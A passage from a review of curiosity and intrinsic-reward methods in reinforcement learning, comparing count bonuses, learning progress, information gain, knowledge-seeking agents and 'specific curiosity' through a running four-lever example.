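An experiment with a simulated robot arm indicates how much the memory matters. The robot received a reward only when it put an object on a particular shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a count-based agent the same definition of a place that Go-Explore used, but it found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore had. The main version of Go-Explore returns to a place by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which a physical robot could not do. A variant learns a policy for travelling back instead. In both versions, someone still has to decide which differences make a place new, and the two Go-Explore scores in the table show how much the results depend on that choice.

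### Worlds that change

A bonus that only shrinks also assumes that the world stays the same. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes an early method without this assumption, Dyna-Q+. Its bonus is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action in that state and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The bonus therefore grows until the agent tries the action in that state again.

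Sutton tested such a bonus in a small maze where only a long route led to the goal. After 3,000 steps he opened a shortcut and left the long route in place. Of the three agents he compared, only Dyna-Q+, which had the bonus, found the shortcut. It earned slightly less than it could have during the first 3,000 steps because it kept checking useless actions. Sutton notes that in a world that never changes, it would eventually fall behind the same agent without the bonus.

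On the lever machine, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and when B gives a reward, Dyna-Q+ would keep returning to C and D about every hundred pulls for as long as it ran. These visits are wasted if the agent knows that the card cannot change. But if somebody might swap the card, the agent's uncertainty about its colour grows with time, and only another look can reduce it.

### Novelty the agent has not met yet

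*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) describes most bonuses as reactive. The agent comes across something new by accident, receives a bonus, and only then learns to go back. By then the novelty may have worn off, and the agent has to unlearn the habit. Sutton's agent avoided part of this problem because it also practised on imagined steps, including actions it had never tried, so the bonus for a neglected action could influence its choices from some distance away.

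Shyam and colleagues' agent, MAX, plans actions that it expects to lead to something new. It trains several models of the environment on different parts of its experience and looks for actions whose results they disagree about. It measures disagreement as the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. On the lever machine, half the models would predict that B pays and half that it does not. The average prediction has an entropy of one bit and each separate prediction has none, so B scores 1, and C scores 1 for the same reason. Every model predicts an even chance for D's coin, so both entropies are one bit and D scores 0. The agent would pull B and C once each and would have no reason to pull D.

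In a chain of 50 states where the effects of left and right were swapped at random in about half the states, MAX tried every possible move within about 15 episodes, while two reactive methods had covered 40 per cent after 60. This comparison favours MAX, because the other two methods were also trying to earn reward while they explored. A fairer test used a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, and one of the reactive agents used the same measure of disagreement as MAX but learned from past experience without planning. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, when the reactive agents were only about halfway. Planning requires models good enough to look ahead with, and the agent has to keep retraining them, so it loses some of the computational savings that made bonuses attractive. The score it plans with also measures expected information gain about how the environment works, rather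 than novelty.

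## The view that curiosity is a reward for learning

The score that MAX plans with depends on what the agent already knows, so the same action in the same place can score high at first and zero later. Some designers define curiosity entirely in terms of the agent's knowledge and reward any change in it. Familiarity and knowledge often grow together, but an agent can pull lever D a thousand times and learn nothing, or go a thousand steps without pulling lever C and still know the colour of its card.

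### From errors to progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber started with a design, published in 1991, that gave an agent a bonus for prediction errors. In another paper that year, he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead, so an error counted only if the agent learned from it.

In the lever example, the agent makes a prediction error of one bit when it first sees C's card, and also when it tosses D. Once it has learned the card's colour, it would predict that card without error, so the improvement is one bit. The toss does not change the agent's predictions, so it would make the same error again, and the improvement is zero.

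Schmidhuber later described the reward in terms of data compression. An agent that predicts well can store its observations in fewer bits, because it needs to record only what it could not have predicted. When it discovers a regularity, its record of the past shrinks, and its reward is the number of bits saved. Schmidhuber called this saving compression progress. Suppose a light alternates between red and blue. A record of a thousand flashes takes a thousand bits until the agent notices the pattern, and hardly any afterwards. A record of a thousand fair coin tosses takes a thousand bits no matter how long the agent studies them, and a record of a blank wall takes almost none from the start. Neither gives any reward, because the agent cannot shrink the record by learning.

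The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues put a similar idea into a robot dog on a play mat. The robot divided the things it could do into groups and kept a separate record of its prediction errors for each. Its reward was the learning progress in a group, which is the average error over an earlier stretch of attempts minus the average over the latest stretch:

$$LP(t) = \bar{e}(t-\tau) - \bar{e}(t)$$

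If the average error at an activity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the progress is 0.3. If the error stays at 0.9 or at 0.1, the progress is zero. The robot therefore spends its time on activities that are currently neither too hard nor too easy for it, and moves on when it stops improving.

A robot cannot measure its progress at something it has never tried, and with few attempts a lucky run can look like progress. This may partly explain why the progress reward of Hou and colleagues was robust to noise but led to less exploration than four other methods when there was no noise.

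### Expected information gain

An agent that keeps a belief state can work out in advance how much it is likely to learn. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, such as which of the four possible lever machines the agent has. The expected information gain of action $a$ in state $s$ is the average reduction in the entropy of $\theta$ that comes from seeing the next state $s'$:

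$$\text{EIG}(s,a) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[H[\theta \mid s']\big]$$

Calculating this directly means updating the belief for every possible result. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. A result multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by the same factor by which that $\theta$ had made the result more likely than the agent's overall prediction did. The agent can therefore get the same number from its predictions alone:

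$$\text{EIG}(s,a) = H\big[p(s' \mid s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(s' \mid s,a,\theta)]\big]$$

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen. The second is the uncertainty that noise would still cause if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the difference between the two as an intrinsic reward in a Bayes-adaptive decision process. Their extrinsic reward depends on the environment state and the action, while their intrinsic reward depends only on the agent's belief.

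For the levers the calculation gives these values, in bits, for a first pull:

| Lever | Total uncertainty about the result | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D, if the agent knows the coin is fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D, if every bias is equally likely | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |

If the agent does not know the bias, the second toss of D is worth 0.197 bits, the third about 0.15 and the hundredth about 0.007. The gain never reaches zero because the agent can always estimate the bias more precisely, so an agent with no other reward would keep tossing.

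Extrinsic reward changes this. Suppose the agent knows the coin is fair and receives a bonus of $\beta$ for each bit. It looks at C's card if $\beta$ is larger than the payment it gives up for one step, which is 1 if B pays and 0.6 if B does not. If it looks, it does so exactly once, whereas with the count bonus in the earlier example it returned 25 times.

### Estimating the gain

Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, studied agents whose only aim was an accurate model of their world. They measured a model's inaccuracy as missing information, the number of bits by which its predictions fall short of the true probabilities, added up over all situations and actions. An agent cannot calculate this, because it does not know the true probabilities. But Little and Sommer proved that it can calculate how much an action will reduce the missing information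 on average. They called the result predicted information gain:

$$\text{PIG}(s,a) = \sum_{s^*} \hat{p}(s^* \mid s,a)\; D_{KL}\big(\hat{p}_{s^*} \,\|\, \hat{p}\,\big)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the agent's current prediction, and $\hat{p}_{s^*}$ is the prediction it would make after seeing the result $s^*$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures, in bits, how much the two differ. The agent imagines each result, works out how much its prediction would change, and averages these amounts.

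For B and C, predicted information gain is one bit, as before. For D with an unknown bias, it is only 0.082 bits, because a first head would move the predicted probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. It measures only the improvement in predicting one more toss, whereas the 0.279 bits cover everything the agent has learned about the bias, which bears on all later tosses.

Little and Sommer tested the measure in 200 worlds of each of three kinds. In worlds with ten states and random transitions, an agent acting at random did almost as well as a control that could jump to any state. In mazes of 36 rooms, an agent that always took the action with the highest predicted gain did no better than random, because the informative places were far away. It learned much faster when it planned ahead, adding up the predicted gains over the next ten steps and heading for distant rooms. In the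 third kind of world, where actions had one, two or three equally likely results, the measure helped even without planning, and planning helped further. An agent that sought out rarely visited states did worse than random in two of the three kinds of world.

Little and Sommer gave these agents starting beliefs that matched how the worlds were generated, an advantage that real agents may lack. The calculation also takes much more computation as the number of states grows, so researchers who work with neural networks have to approximate it.

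Houthooft and colleagues introduced VIME in 2016. It uses a variational model, which replaces the exact belief with a simpler distribution that is easy to update. VIME's prediction network stores a bell curve for each weight instead of a single number. After each step, the program adjusts the curves to fit what happened, and the bonus measures how far they moved. A surprising observation that leaves the curves where they were gets almost no bonus. Caron and colleagues point out that an agent can calculate this kind of bonus only after seeing the result, which makes it hard to use for planning.

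An ensemble of models like the one in MAX avoids the update by averaging over the models instead of over the belief. The models' disagreement then estimates the expected gain of an action the agent has not yet taken. Plan2Explore, by Sekar and colleagues (2020), extends the method to camera images by building a compact model of what the agent sees and rewarding disagreement among predictions of that model's next state. The estimate depends on the models being varied. If they all make the same mistake, they agree, and the estimated gain is low even though the agent still has something to learn.

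Caron and colleagues prove that the information-gain reward fades to zero as the agent gathers data, provided its starting belief does not exclude the truth, so the bonus eventually stops distorting the task. The agent may still not have found the best policy by then, because Kolter and Ng's result about bonuses that shrink too fast still applies.

To test the reward, Caron and colleagues simulated a car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and added random disturbances to its motion. They compared a bonus for expected information gain, estimated with an ensemble, with a bonus for the entropy of the agent's prediction, which also includes uncertainty from noise. Both agents trained on imagined sequences of 100 steps. In 20 runs of 1,000 steps each, the information-gain agent got the car out 17 times when the noise was the same everywhere and 18 times when it varied with speed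 and position. The entropy agent succeeded 10 and 8 times. With uniform noise, agents with the same bonuses that did not imagine future steps never succeeded.

In a separate set of mazes, planning without the information reward helped little, so the gain came from combining the two. Caron and colleagues note that planning uses more computation to reduce the experience needed, and that simpler bonuses may be enough where experience is easy to gather.

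### Agents that seek only knowledge

The most general version of this view comes from the theory of idealised agents. AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. It updates these probabilities as it goes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. AIXI also needs someone to define its reward. Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent that doesn't, because it seeks only knowledge.

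Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three such agents. Each gives every possible environment $\nu$ a probability $w_\nu$ and predicts an observation $e$ by averaging over them:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

The Shannon agent's reward for an observation is $-\log_2 \xi(e)$, its surprise in bits. The Square agent's reward is $-\xi(e)$, which also favours unlikely observations but can never exceed zero. The Kullback–Leibler agent's reward is information gain. All three plan ahead to maximise their total reward.

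In a world without randomness, the Shannon agent is a good learner. Every possible environment gives each observation a probability of either 0 or 1, so an observation can be unlikely only if some of the environments rule it out. Seeing it eliminates those environments, and the bits of surprise equal the bits of information. With randomness, surprise can exceed information. A toss of D's fair coin has a probability of one half under every possible machine, so it gives the Shannon agent one bit of reward each time but eliminates no machines. The Shannon agent would pull D for ever, like an agent with a prediction-error bonus, while the Kullback–Leibler agent gets no reward from D because it learns nothing there.

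*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that agents seeking either surprise or information gain behave optimally in the long run in all deterministic computable environments. Optimal in the long run means that the total surprise or information gain an agent can expect comes to match the best it could still achieve from the situation it has reached. In environments with randomness, only the information-gain agent has this guarantee.

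*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) also proves that this agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI, by contrast, learns to judge its own policy correctly but may never learn what the alternatives would have brought. Even the knowledge-seeking agent cannot settle some questions. *AIXIjs*, a 2017 thesis that accompanies the comparison by Aslanides and colleagues, gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. However many emeralds an agent examines, a version with a later date will survive.

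Aslanides and colleagues ran approximate versions of the three agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. An agent could sense only whether the neighbouring squares were walls. One square held a dispenser that paid out three times in four, at random. When the experimenters put a source of random signals next to the start, the Shannon and Square agents stayed there and stopped exploring, while the Kullback–Leibler agent ignored it. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives the results without the noise source, as the average share of the maze that each agent had visited after 200 steps in 50 runs:

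| Agent | Agent had to learn the whole maze | Agent knew the maze but not where the dispenser was |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Square | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Shannon | 72.7% | 65.9% |

In the right-hand column, finding the dispenser resolved the agent's only uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler agent then wandered at random, because every action had zero value for it. The Shannon and Square agents stayed at the dispenser, whose random rewards were the only remaining source of noise. The difference between the columns shows how much this kind of curiosity depends on which possibilities the designer includes in the agent's beliefs.

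By staying at the dispenser, the Shannon and Square agents earned more reward than an agent with the same beliefs and planner that was trying to earn reward. In theory, no agent with the same beliefs should do better on average than one that plans perfectly for reward. The thesis doesn't explain the result, but the planner was approximate and may have worked better for some goals than others. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures.

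Surprise and learning are easy to confuse in larger systems too. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) trained DreamerV3, an agent that learns a compact model of its world from images, with several intrinsic rewards. One of these, information gain, measured how much the model's prediction of its next internal state differed from its estimate after seeing the image. In a world with harmless walls that moved at random, the agent trained on this reward kept following the walls and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

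Their formula suggests a narrower explanation. The comparison measures how much the agent learned from the image about the present state, not how much the image changed the agent's model of how the world works. On lever D it would give one bit for every toss, the same reward the Shannon agent gets.

### Knowledge of no use

An agent with this drive learns things nobody needs to know. It values seeing C's card as much as testing B, since each provides one bit of information. If the machine had a thousand more levers like C, the agent would look at about 500 cards on average before trying B, while a reward-seeking agent with enough pulls left would try B at once. Lu and colleagues call this danger the "curse of curiosity".

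Little and Sommer found some evidence that exploring to learn prepares an agent for later tasks. They interrupted their agents at several points and used each agent's model of the world to plan for two tasks it had not prepared for, reaching given states and collecting rewards. Only the agent that planned for predicted information gain was among the best performers on both tasks in all three kinds of world. It also outperformed a reward-driven learner that had practised by travelling to goals it set for itself. Psychologists similarly suggest that animals explore because an accurate picture of the world helps with many later needs.

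But these worlds were small, with 10 or 36 states, and the test tasks could involve any state, so almost every fact was potentially useful. The result is weak evidence about worlds where most facts are irrelevant to every task.

Another answer is to have the agent explore for knowledge only some of the time. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, normally pursues reward. When the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it explores like the Kullback–Leibler agent for a while. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually explores to fill small gaps in its knowledge too. Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores at random moments, and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Both agents eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any environment a computer could simulate, though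 BayesExp does so only on average over time. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may stop exploring if it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain.

### Danger

Some of the things an agent can find out are harmful to it. In a simpler test, Mantiuk and colleagues put an agent in a grid with walls, slippery ice, and lava that ended the episode if the agent touched it. They ran each intrinsic reward for 10,000 steps in five rounds. The agent that sought predicted information gain discovered more of the grid than any other, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slide, and slid into the lava. Some of this repetition did help it learn, since estimating a probability takes many trials, as with the unknown coin. An agent rewarded for empowerment, which measures how much control its actions give it over what happens next, stayed at the start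 and never died. Adding the two rewards gave more discoveries per death than either alone.

In theory, a knowledge-seeker has some reason to be careful, but only while it has enough left to learn. Orseau and colleagues showed that the Kullback–Leibler agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn. Suppose the lever machine has a fifth lever, E, which either does nothing or stops the machine for good, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Pulling E first would teach the agent one bit but might stop it from learning the two bits it could get from B and C, so it pulls B and C first. If it knows that D's coin is fair, it then pulls E, because no other lever can teach it anything.

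In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a stronger result about agents that pursue reward but explore as thoroughly as Inq or BayesExp. If such an agent is certain to do as well as possible in the long run in every computable environment, then any event it keeps having a real chance to cause will eventually happen, including its own destruction. It can avoid destruction only by becoming unable to destroy itself, and it would then probably have lost much of its power to act, which is what Cohen and colleagues mean by incapacitated.

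The proof starts from an agent that has tried some course of action a thousand times and then gives it up for good. Its experience is consistent with a world exactly like the real one, except that the next try would bring the highest possible reward for ever. A computer could simulate that world, so an agent that must do well in every world a computer could simulate has to keep trying everything. If a course of action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent on each try, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred tries and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand.

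The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly the highest reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also describes behaviour in the limit, so it doesn't establish when the disaster would happen. Most importantly, it applies to a guarantee that covers every computable environment. An agent whose starting belief gives strange possibilities very little weight can stop exploring, as AIXI does. Cohen and his two colleagues, one of whom is AIXI's creator, Hutter, consider this reasonable.

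Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores by letting a mentor, who could be a person, choose some of its actions. The rest of the time, which is most of it, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more about the world and the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. In a simple test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents that explore everything. Its safety depends on the mentor, because it will explore whatever the mentor chooses to try.

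## The view that curiosity is the pursuit of a particular answer

An agent rewarded for learning gets the same reward for every bit of information, whatever it is about. But a reader halfway through a detective novel wants to know who the murderer is, and a page with just as much information about train timetables would not satisfy them. Ady and colleagues model machine curiosity on this narrower desire for one particular piece of information, which they call specific curiosity. They describe it through five properties rather than a single definition, so that later researchers can add to the list.

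### Where the idea comes from

The word "specific" comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in 1960 distinguished specific exploration, which aims to learn a particular thing, from diversive exploration, which aims to relieve boredom or find stimulation. Looking up the name of a half-recognised actor is specific exploration, while flicking through TV channels is diversive. Berlyne suspected that diversive exploration had little to do with curiosity. An agent with a novelty bonus behaves more like the person flicking through channels.

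In a 1994 review, George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises when a person's attention settles on a gap between what they know and what they want to know. He thought the gap felt like a deprivation, which the missing information relieves. Ady and colleagues accept this account but find the term "information gap" too loose to turn into a program, so they borrow a more exact one from the philosopher Ilhan Inan.

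In *Curiosity and Ignorance*, the opening article of the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy*'s *Symposium on Themes from Work of Ilhan Inan* (2016), Inan calls a term inostensible for a person who does not know what it refers to. If Sherlock Holmes finds that one person acting alone killed Smith, he can form the description "the murderer of Smith" without knowing whom it picks out. If he is instead curious whether Jones is the murderer, he has a complete statement and lacks only its truth value. One discovery may settle both questions, but Holmes can ask who the murderer is before he has any suspects. On the lever machine, someone who wonders whether B pays wants to know if a statement is true, while someone who wonders what colour C's card is wants to identify something unknown. The difference hardly matters there, because the card has only two possible colours.

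Inan also argues that awareness of one's ignorance is not enough for curiosity. Someone who reads that the head of UEFA is under investigation may realise they don't know who that is and turn the page. They become curious only if the subject also interests them.

### A question built from familiar parts

Ady and colleagues take their main example from G. K. Chesterton's *The Innocence of Father Brown*, in which a neat, white-papered room has "an odd splash of some dark fluid" on one wall. A reader may wonder how it got there. Readers don't know the story, but they know what fluids and walls are, and what it means for something dark to end up somewhere. They can combine these ideas into a rough concept of the missing story. Ady and colleagues, following Inan, call this known unknown an inostensible concept.

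The concept helps the reader recognise an answer, because only a story that ends with dark fluid on that wall will fit. It also lets them plan how to find one, such as by reading on or asking a friend who has finished the book. On the next page a waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup at the wall, and a reader who trusts the waiter stops wondering.

Ady and colleagues argue that the situation that raises a question must differ from the one that answers it. If seeing a stain told someone how it got there, they would have nothing left to be curious about. In an apparent exception the paper considers, a customer in a bookshop hears a floorboard make a peculiar noise and steps on the same spot again to find out whether their own weight caused it. The place and the action are the same, but the first noise only raised the question, and the customer needs several consistent repetitions to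 answer it. So the two situations may differ only in what the learner already knows.

Researchers have often blurred this distinction. Dubey and Griffiths, for example, treated a trivia question and its answer as a single stimulus, so it is unclear whether a curious person is pursuing the question or the answer.

### Directedness towards the answer

Specific curiosity motivates a learner to do whatever should lead to the missing information. Ady and colleagues call this directedness towards inostensible referents, where the referent is what the learner wants to know about. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with trivia questions. Curious participants have spent a token, broken the seal on an envelope, or chosen to wait for an answer instead of skipping to the next question. When the answer simply appeared after a delay, curious people looked in advance at the place where it would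 be. Other participants pressed a key to see a sharp version of a blurred picture.

These results are good evidence that people will give up a little to learn one useless fact. They are weaker evidence of planning, because the experimenter supplied both the question and the way to answer it.

In one field study, people had to take a longer route to get the answer. Polman, Ruttan and Peck, who wrote about this approach in the journal article *Using curiosity to incentivize the choice of 'should' options* (2022), put trivia questions beside the lifts in a university building and promised the answers in the stairwell. They chose questions with several answers so that people would keep climbing. Peck told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that sensors counted people on the stairs for nine days before the signs went up and 23 days afterwards, and that stair use rose by 8.3 per cent. Medical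 Xpress (2016) reported a second field study, in which grocery shoppers bought 10 per cent more fresh produce when a sign had the set-up of a joke and the bag closure had the punchline.

The stairwell figure compares an earlier period with a later one, so the weather or the timetable may explain part of it. Any sign beside a lift might also remind people that there are stairs. Polman and colleagues told people where to look, and Ady and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied whether curious people can make a complicated plan on their own.

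Curious people do not always take the quickest route to an answer. In one experiment in *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, Columbia University undergraduates could ask for the answer to a trivia question whenever they liked, and they waited longer when they were curious. The title suggests that they wanted to work it out for themselves. This fits the view that curiosity is the pursuit of a particular answer, if thinking counts as one way to pursue it, but it means that how quickly someone asks for the answer is a poor measure of how curious they are.

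### Cessation when satisfied

Once the learner has the answer, curiosity about that question ends, and so does the motivation to seek the same observation again. Ady and colleagues contrast this with a rat in a box, which keeps pressing a lever as long as food keeps coming. People do reread favourite novels, but on this account they must do so for some reason other than to find out what happens.

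There is little direct evidence that curiosity is the pursuit of a particular answer, though the claim seems obvious. Ady and colleagues found one notable test, in Wiggin, Reimann and Jain's *Curiosity Tempts Indulgence* (2019). Wiggin and colleagues showed 193 students 15 blurred pictures and asked them to guess what each one was. In half of the conditions, students saw the clear picture after each guess, and in the other half they did not. On a ten-item questionnaire afterwards, the students who had never seen the clear pictures reported more curiosity.

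The comparison is flawed because Wiggin and colleagues asked only the students without answers to rate, after every picture, how curious they were to see it, and the repeated question may have raised their scores. Another experiment in the same article seemed to show that curiosity made people prefer a luxurious gym to an ordinary one. Joe and Leif (2020) repeated it with 3,007 people in *Data Replicada #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. The original instructions had told curious participants to choose in an exploratory frame of mind, and the effect disappeared when Joe and Leif removed that instruction. Their replication did not test whether answers end curiosity, so the main evidence on that question is still the picture experiment, which is weak.

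Fastrich and Murayama (2018) reported that participants were more likely to be curious about a trivia question if they had been curious about the one before it, whether or not they had received the earlier answer. The researchers called this the curiosity carry-over effect and concluded that curiosity can persist after an answer and shift to the next gap in knowledge. This appears to contradict the view that curiosity is the pursuit of a particular answer. Ady and colleagues reply that the first instance of curiosity does end, but leaves a readiness to become curious about something else.

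The reply is consistent and has some outside support. In *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts*, people remembered an unrelated school fact slightly less well when the accompanying trivia question had made them more curious. This held even in a version where the fact came after people had satisfied their curiosity, so some effect of curiosity seems to outlast the answer.

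But the reply also weakens the blurred-picture result, because a questionnaire about how curious someone feels in general cannot distinguish interest in the old question from readiness for a new one. A better test would offer people the same answer again and measure how much they would give up to get it.

### Voluntary exposure

People also put themselves in situations that will make them curious. They buy mystery novels and puzzles because these raise questions they cannot yet answer. Loewenstein thought this needed explaining, since he took unsatisfied curiosity to be unpleasant. The psychologist Paul Silvia has objected that there is little evidence that it is unpleasant, and Ady and colleagues leave unpleasantness off their list.

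Their main evidence for voluntary exposure is how much time and money people spend. Puzzle games earned the second-highest revenue of any kind of mobile game in the United States and Canada in 2021. But sales figures don't show why people buy something, and people may also buy a mystery novel for its characters or setting, or to pass a train journey.

Hsee, Ruan and Lu (2015) report in *Creating Happiness By First Inducing and Then Satisfying a Desire* that making people curious and then satisfying their curiosity can leave them happier overall, but that people do not realise this and do not seek it out. In four later experiments, Ruan, Hsee and Lu offered participants the experience of being teased with missing information and then receiving it, and most declined.

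Ruan and colleagues suggested that only a minority of people seek uncertainty, or that people seek it when they control when the answer comes, as a reader does with a book. Ady and colleagues doubt that only a minority seek it, given the size of the puzzle and mystery industries. They hypothesize that people learn to prefer uncertainty by becoming curious and finding answers many times in similar settings, and that a laboratory is too unfamiliar for them to have learned this there. If they are right, participants should begin to choose the teasing after enough rounds of it. Until this is tested, voluntary exposure has the most mixed human evidence of the five properties.

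### Transience

Curiosity can also end without an answer, when something else takes the learner's attention. A shopper who sees a magazine at the till may badly want to know about a film star's family troubles, then forget about them on the way out.

Ady and colleagues argue that transience, the ability of curiosity to end without an answer, is useful. A learner can form a concept of something that does not exist or that it could never find, such as the location of the nearest teapot in orbit around the Earth. If only an answer could end its curiosity, it would search forever. Transience also lets it drop a question when something urgent happens.

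Golman and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing this. They gave people either puzzles or a test of reading emotions in faces, then offered them the puzzle solution or their test score in return for repeated clicking or an extra task. People who received the offer immediately were more willing to do the work than those who received it 24 hours later. Ady and colleagues call this a partial demonstration, because the offer itself draws attention back to the question.

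In *Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers?* (2025), participants saw 60 trivia questions, half of them twice, with the answer to a repeated question appearing only the second time. Their curiosity about a repeated question was roughly the same both times. Curiosity that lapses through distraction may therefore return at full strength if the question comes up again soon enough. Neither experiment measured curiosity during the interval, when transience is supposed to occur.

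### Coherent long-term learning

The fifth property, coherent long-term learning, is that curiosity favours questions connected to what the learner already knows. The first four properties could also describe a learner that pursues one unrelated fact after another. Ady and colleagues cite evidence that people's estimates of their own knowledge predict how curious they are. They suggest that curiosity about a subject gradually builds knowledge of it and a liking for it, and that this lasting interest then directs attention to further questions about it.

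Some evidence supports each half of the loop. Ruan and colleagues showed some participants an animation in which a gift card slid slowly out of an envelope, and showed others the whole card immediately. Those who had to wait to learn which shop it was for had a better opinion of the shop afterwards. Memory studies show that curiosity helps people remember answers. In *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation*, 23 people recalled 63 per cent of the answers to questions that had made them very curious and 40 per cent of the others. *Motivation to Learn* found a benefit a week later, which was not explained by people studying the more interesting answers for longer.

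These experiments used isolated trivia and single brands, so they show that curious people remember an answer, but not that curiosity gradually builds a connected body of knowledge. Ady and colleagues present the two-way relation between curiosity and interest as a hypothesis.

### Goals about knowledge in planning and logic

Computer scientists had given programs goals of this kind long before. In classical planning, a program works out a series of actions to get from a starting situation to a goal. Most goals concern the world, such as having a door locked. A knowledge goal concerns the program's own information, such as knowing whether the door is locked, and trying the handle achieves it without changing the door. In the 1980s Robert Moore worked out a logic in which actions can require knowledge and produce it. For example, an agent that needs the combination to open a safe may first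 plan to read the paper it is written on.

Keith Golden and Daniel Weld pointed out in the 1990s that a goal of finding something out must specify a time. A robot that locks a door will know that the door is locked, but it will not have found out whether it was locked when somebody asked. Their planning language rules out this shortcut by letting a goal refer to the situation at the start.

A planner with a knowledge goal directs its actions toward a particular answer and stops once it has that answer. It does not seek situations that raise new questions, because a person supplies its goals. Ady and colleagues see a similar partial resemblance to curiosity in options, which are short-term policies that a reinforcement learning agent follows until a stopping condition holds. An option can end when the agent reaches its target, as curiosity does when it is satisfied, or when it has taken too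 long, as when curiosity lapses.

A more recent definition comes from research on storytelling. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Bosser and colleagues (2024), in *What killed the cat?*, define curiosity about a formula, meaning a statement in logic that is either true or false. If $B$ is everything the agent knows or assumes up to now, the agent is curious about the formula $\varphi$ when it is aware of $\varphi$ and

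$$B \nvdash \varphi \quad\text{and}\quad B \nvdash \neg\varphi$$

The two conditions mean that the agent can infer neither $\varphi$ nor its opposite. An agent becomes aware of something when it appears in a fact the agent has learned, or when one of the agent's rules links it to something the agent is already aware of.

In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, Cecilia comes into her office and finds a box on her desk that was not there before. Under her rules, only Albert or Erwin could have put it there, so she becomes aware of both possibilities but cannot settle either. If Albert tells her that he did it, she is no longer curious whether he did. She is surprised by the box but not curious whether it is there, because she can see it. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues prove that an agent surprised by a fact is not curious about it and was not curious about it just before. A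 bonus for surprise therefore rewards the agent for learning facts it was not curious about. Cecilia's surprise does raise a new question, who put the box there, and this fits Ady and colleagues' description of a curiosity-inducing situation.

The definition fits known unknowns better than it fits curiosity, because it leaves out the interest that Inan requires. Under this definition, Cecilia is curious about every statement she is aware of and cannot settle. The definition also covers only questions of whether something is true. "Who put the box there?" breaks down into two such questions because Cecilia has a list of suspects, but Holmes may have none. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues propose to measure the strength of curiosity by counting the causal links between a statement and others. In their example, Cecilia is most curious about whether the contents of the box are visible, although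 she already knows they are not, so the measure still needs work.

### The four levers

Suppose an agent wants to know the colour of the card behind lever C. It pulls C once, sees the card and stops. If somebody had already told it the colour, it would not pull C at all. An agent rewarded for information gain also pulls C only once, but it is equally drawn to lever B and to any other lever it could learn from. The first agent would ignore those levers.

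Its behaviour depends entirely on the question:

| Question | What the agent does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is C's card? | pulls C | after one pull |
| Does B pay? | pulls B | after one pull |
| What will D's coin show next? | pulls D | after one pull |
| How biased is D's coin, if the agent does not know? | pulls D repeatedly | when it considers its estimate good enough |

The question about D's next toss shows a weakness. After each toss, an agent could ask about the next. Each answer would properly end that instance of curiosity, but the agent would be as stuck as one watching a noisy TV. Only a preference for questions that build on earlier answers, as in coherent long-term learning, would get it away from D. The question about the bias has no natural end, so the agent needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Ady and colleagues say that this amount varies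 with the question, and that three or four repetitions might be enough for the floorboard, but they give no general rule.

To include voluntary exposure, the example needs an extra lever, F, which puts a new card face down behind C. Pulling F doesn't answer any question, but an agent that likes to become curious would pull F, then C, then F again. Similarly, a reader returns to the bookstore for a new question and opens the book for the answer. An agent that plans ahead for information gain would also alternate between F and C if its designer counted the colour of each new card as a fact worth learning.

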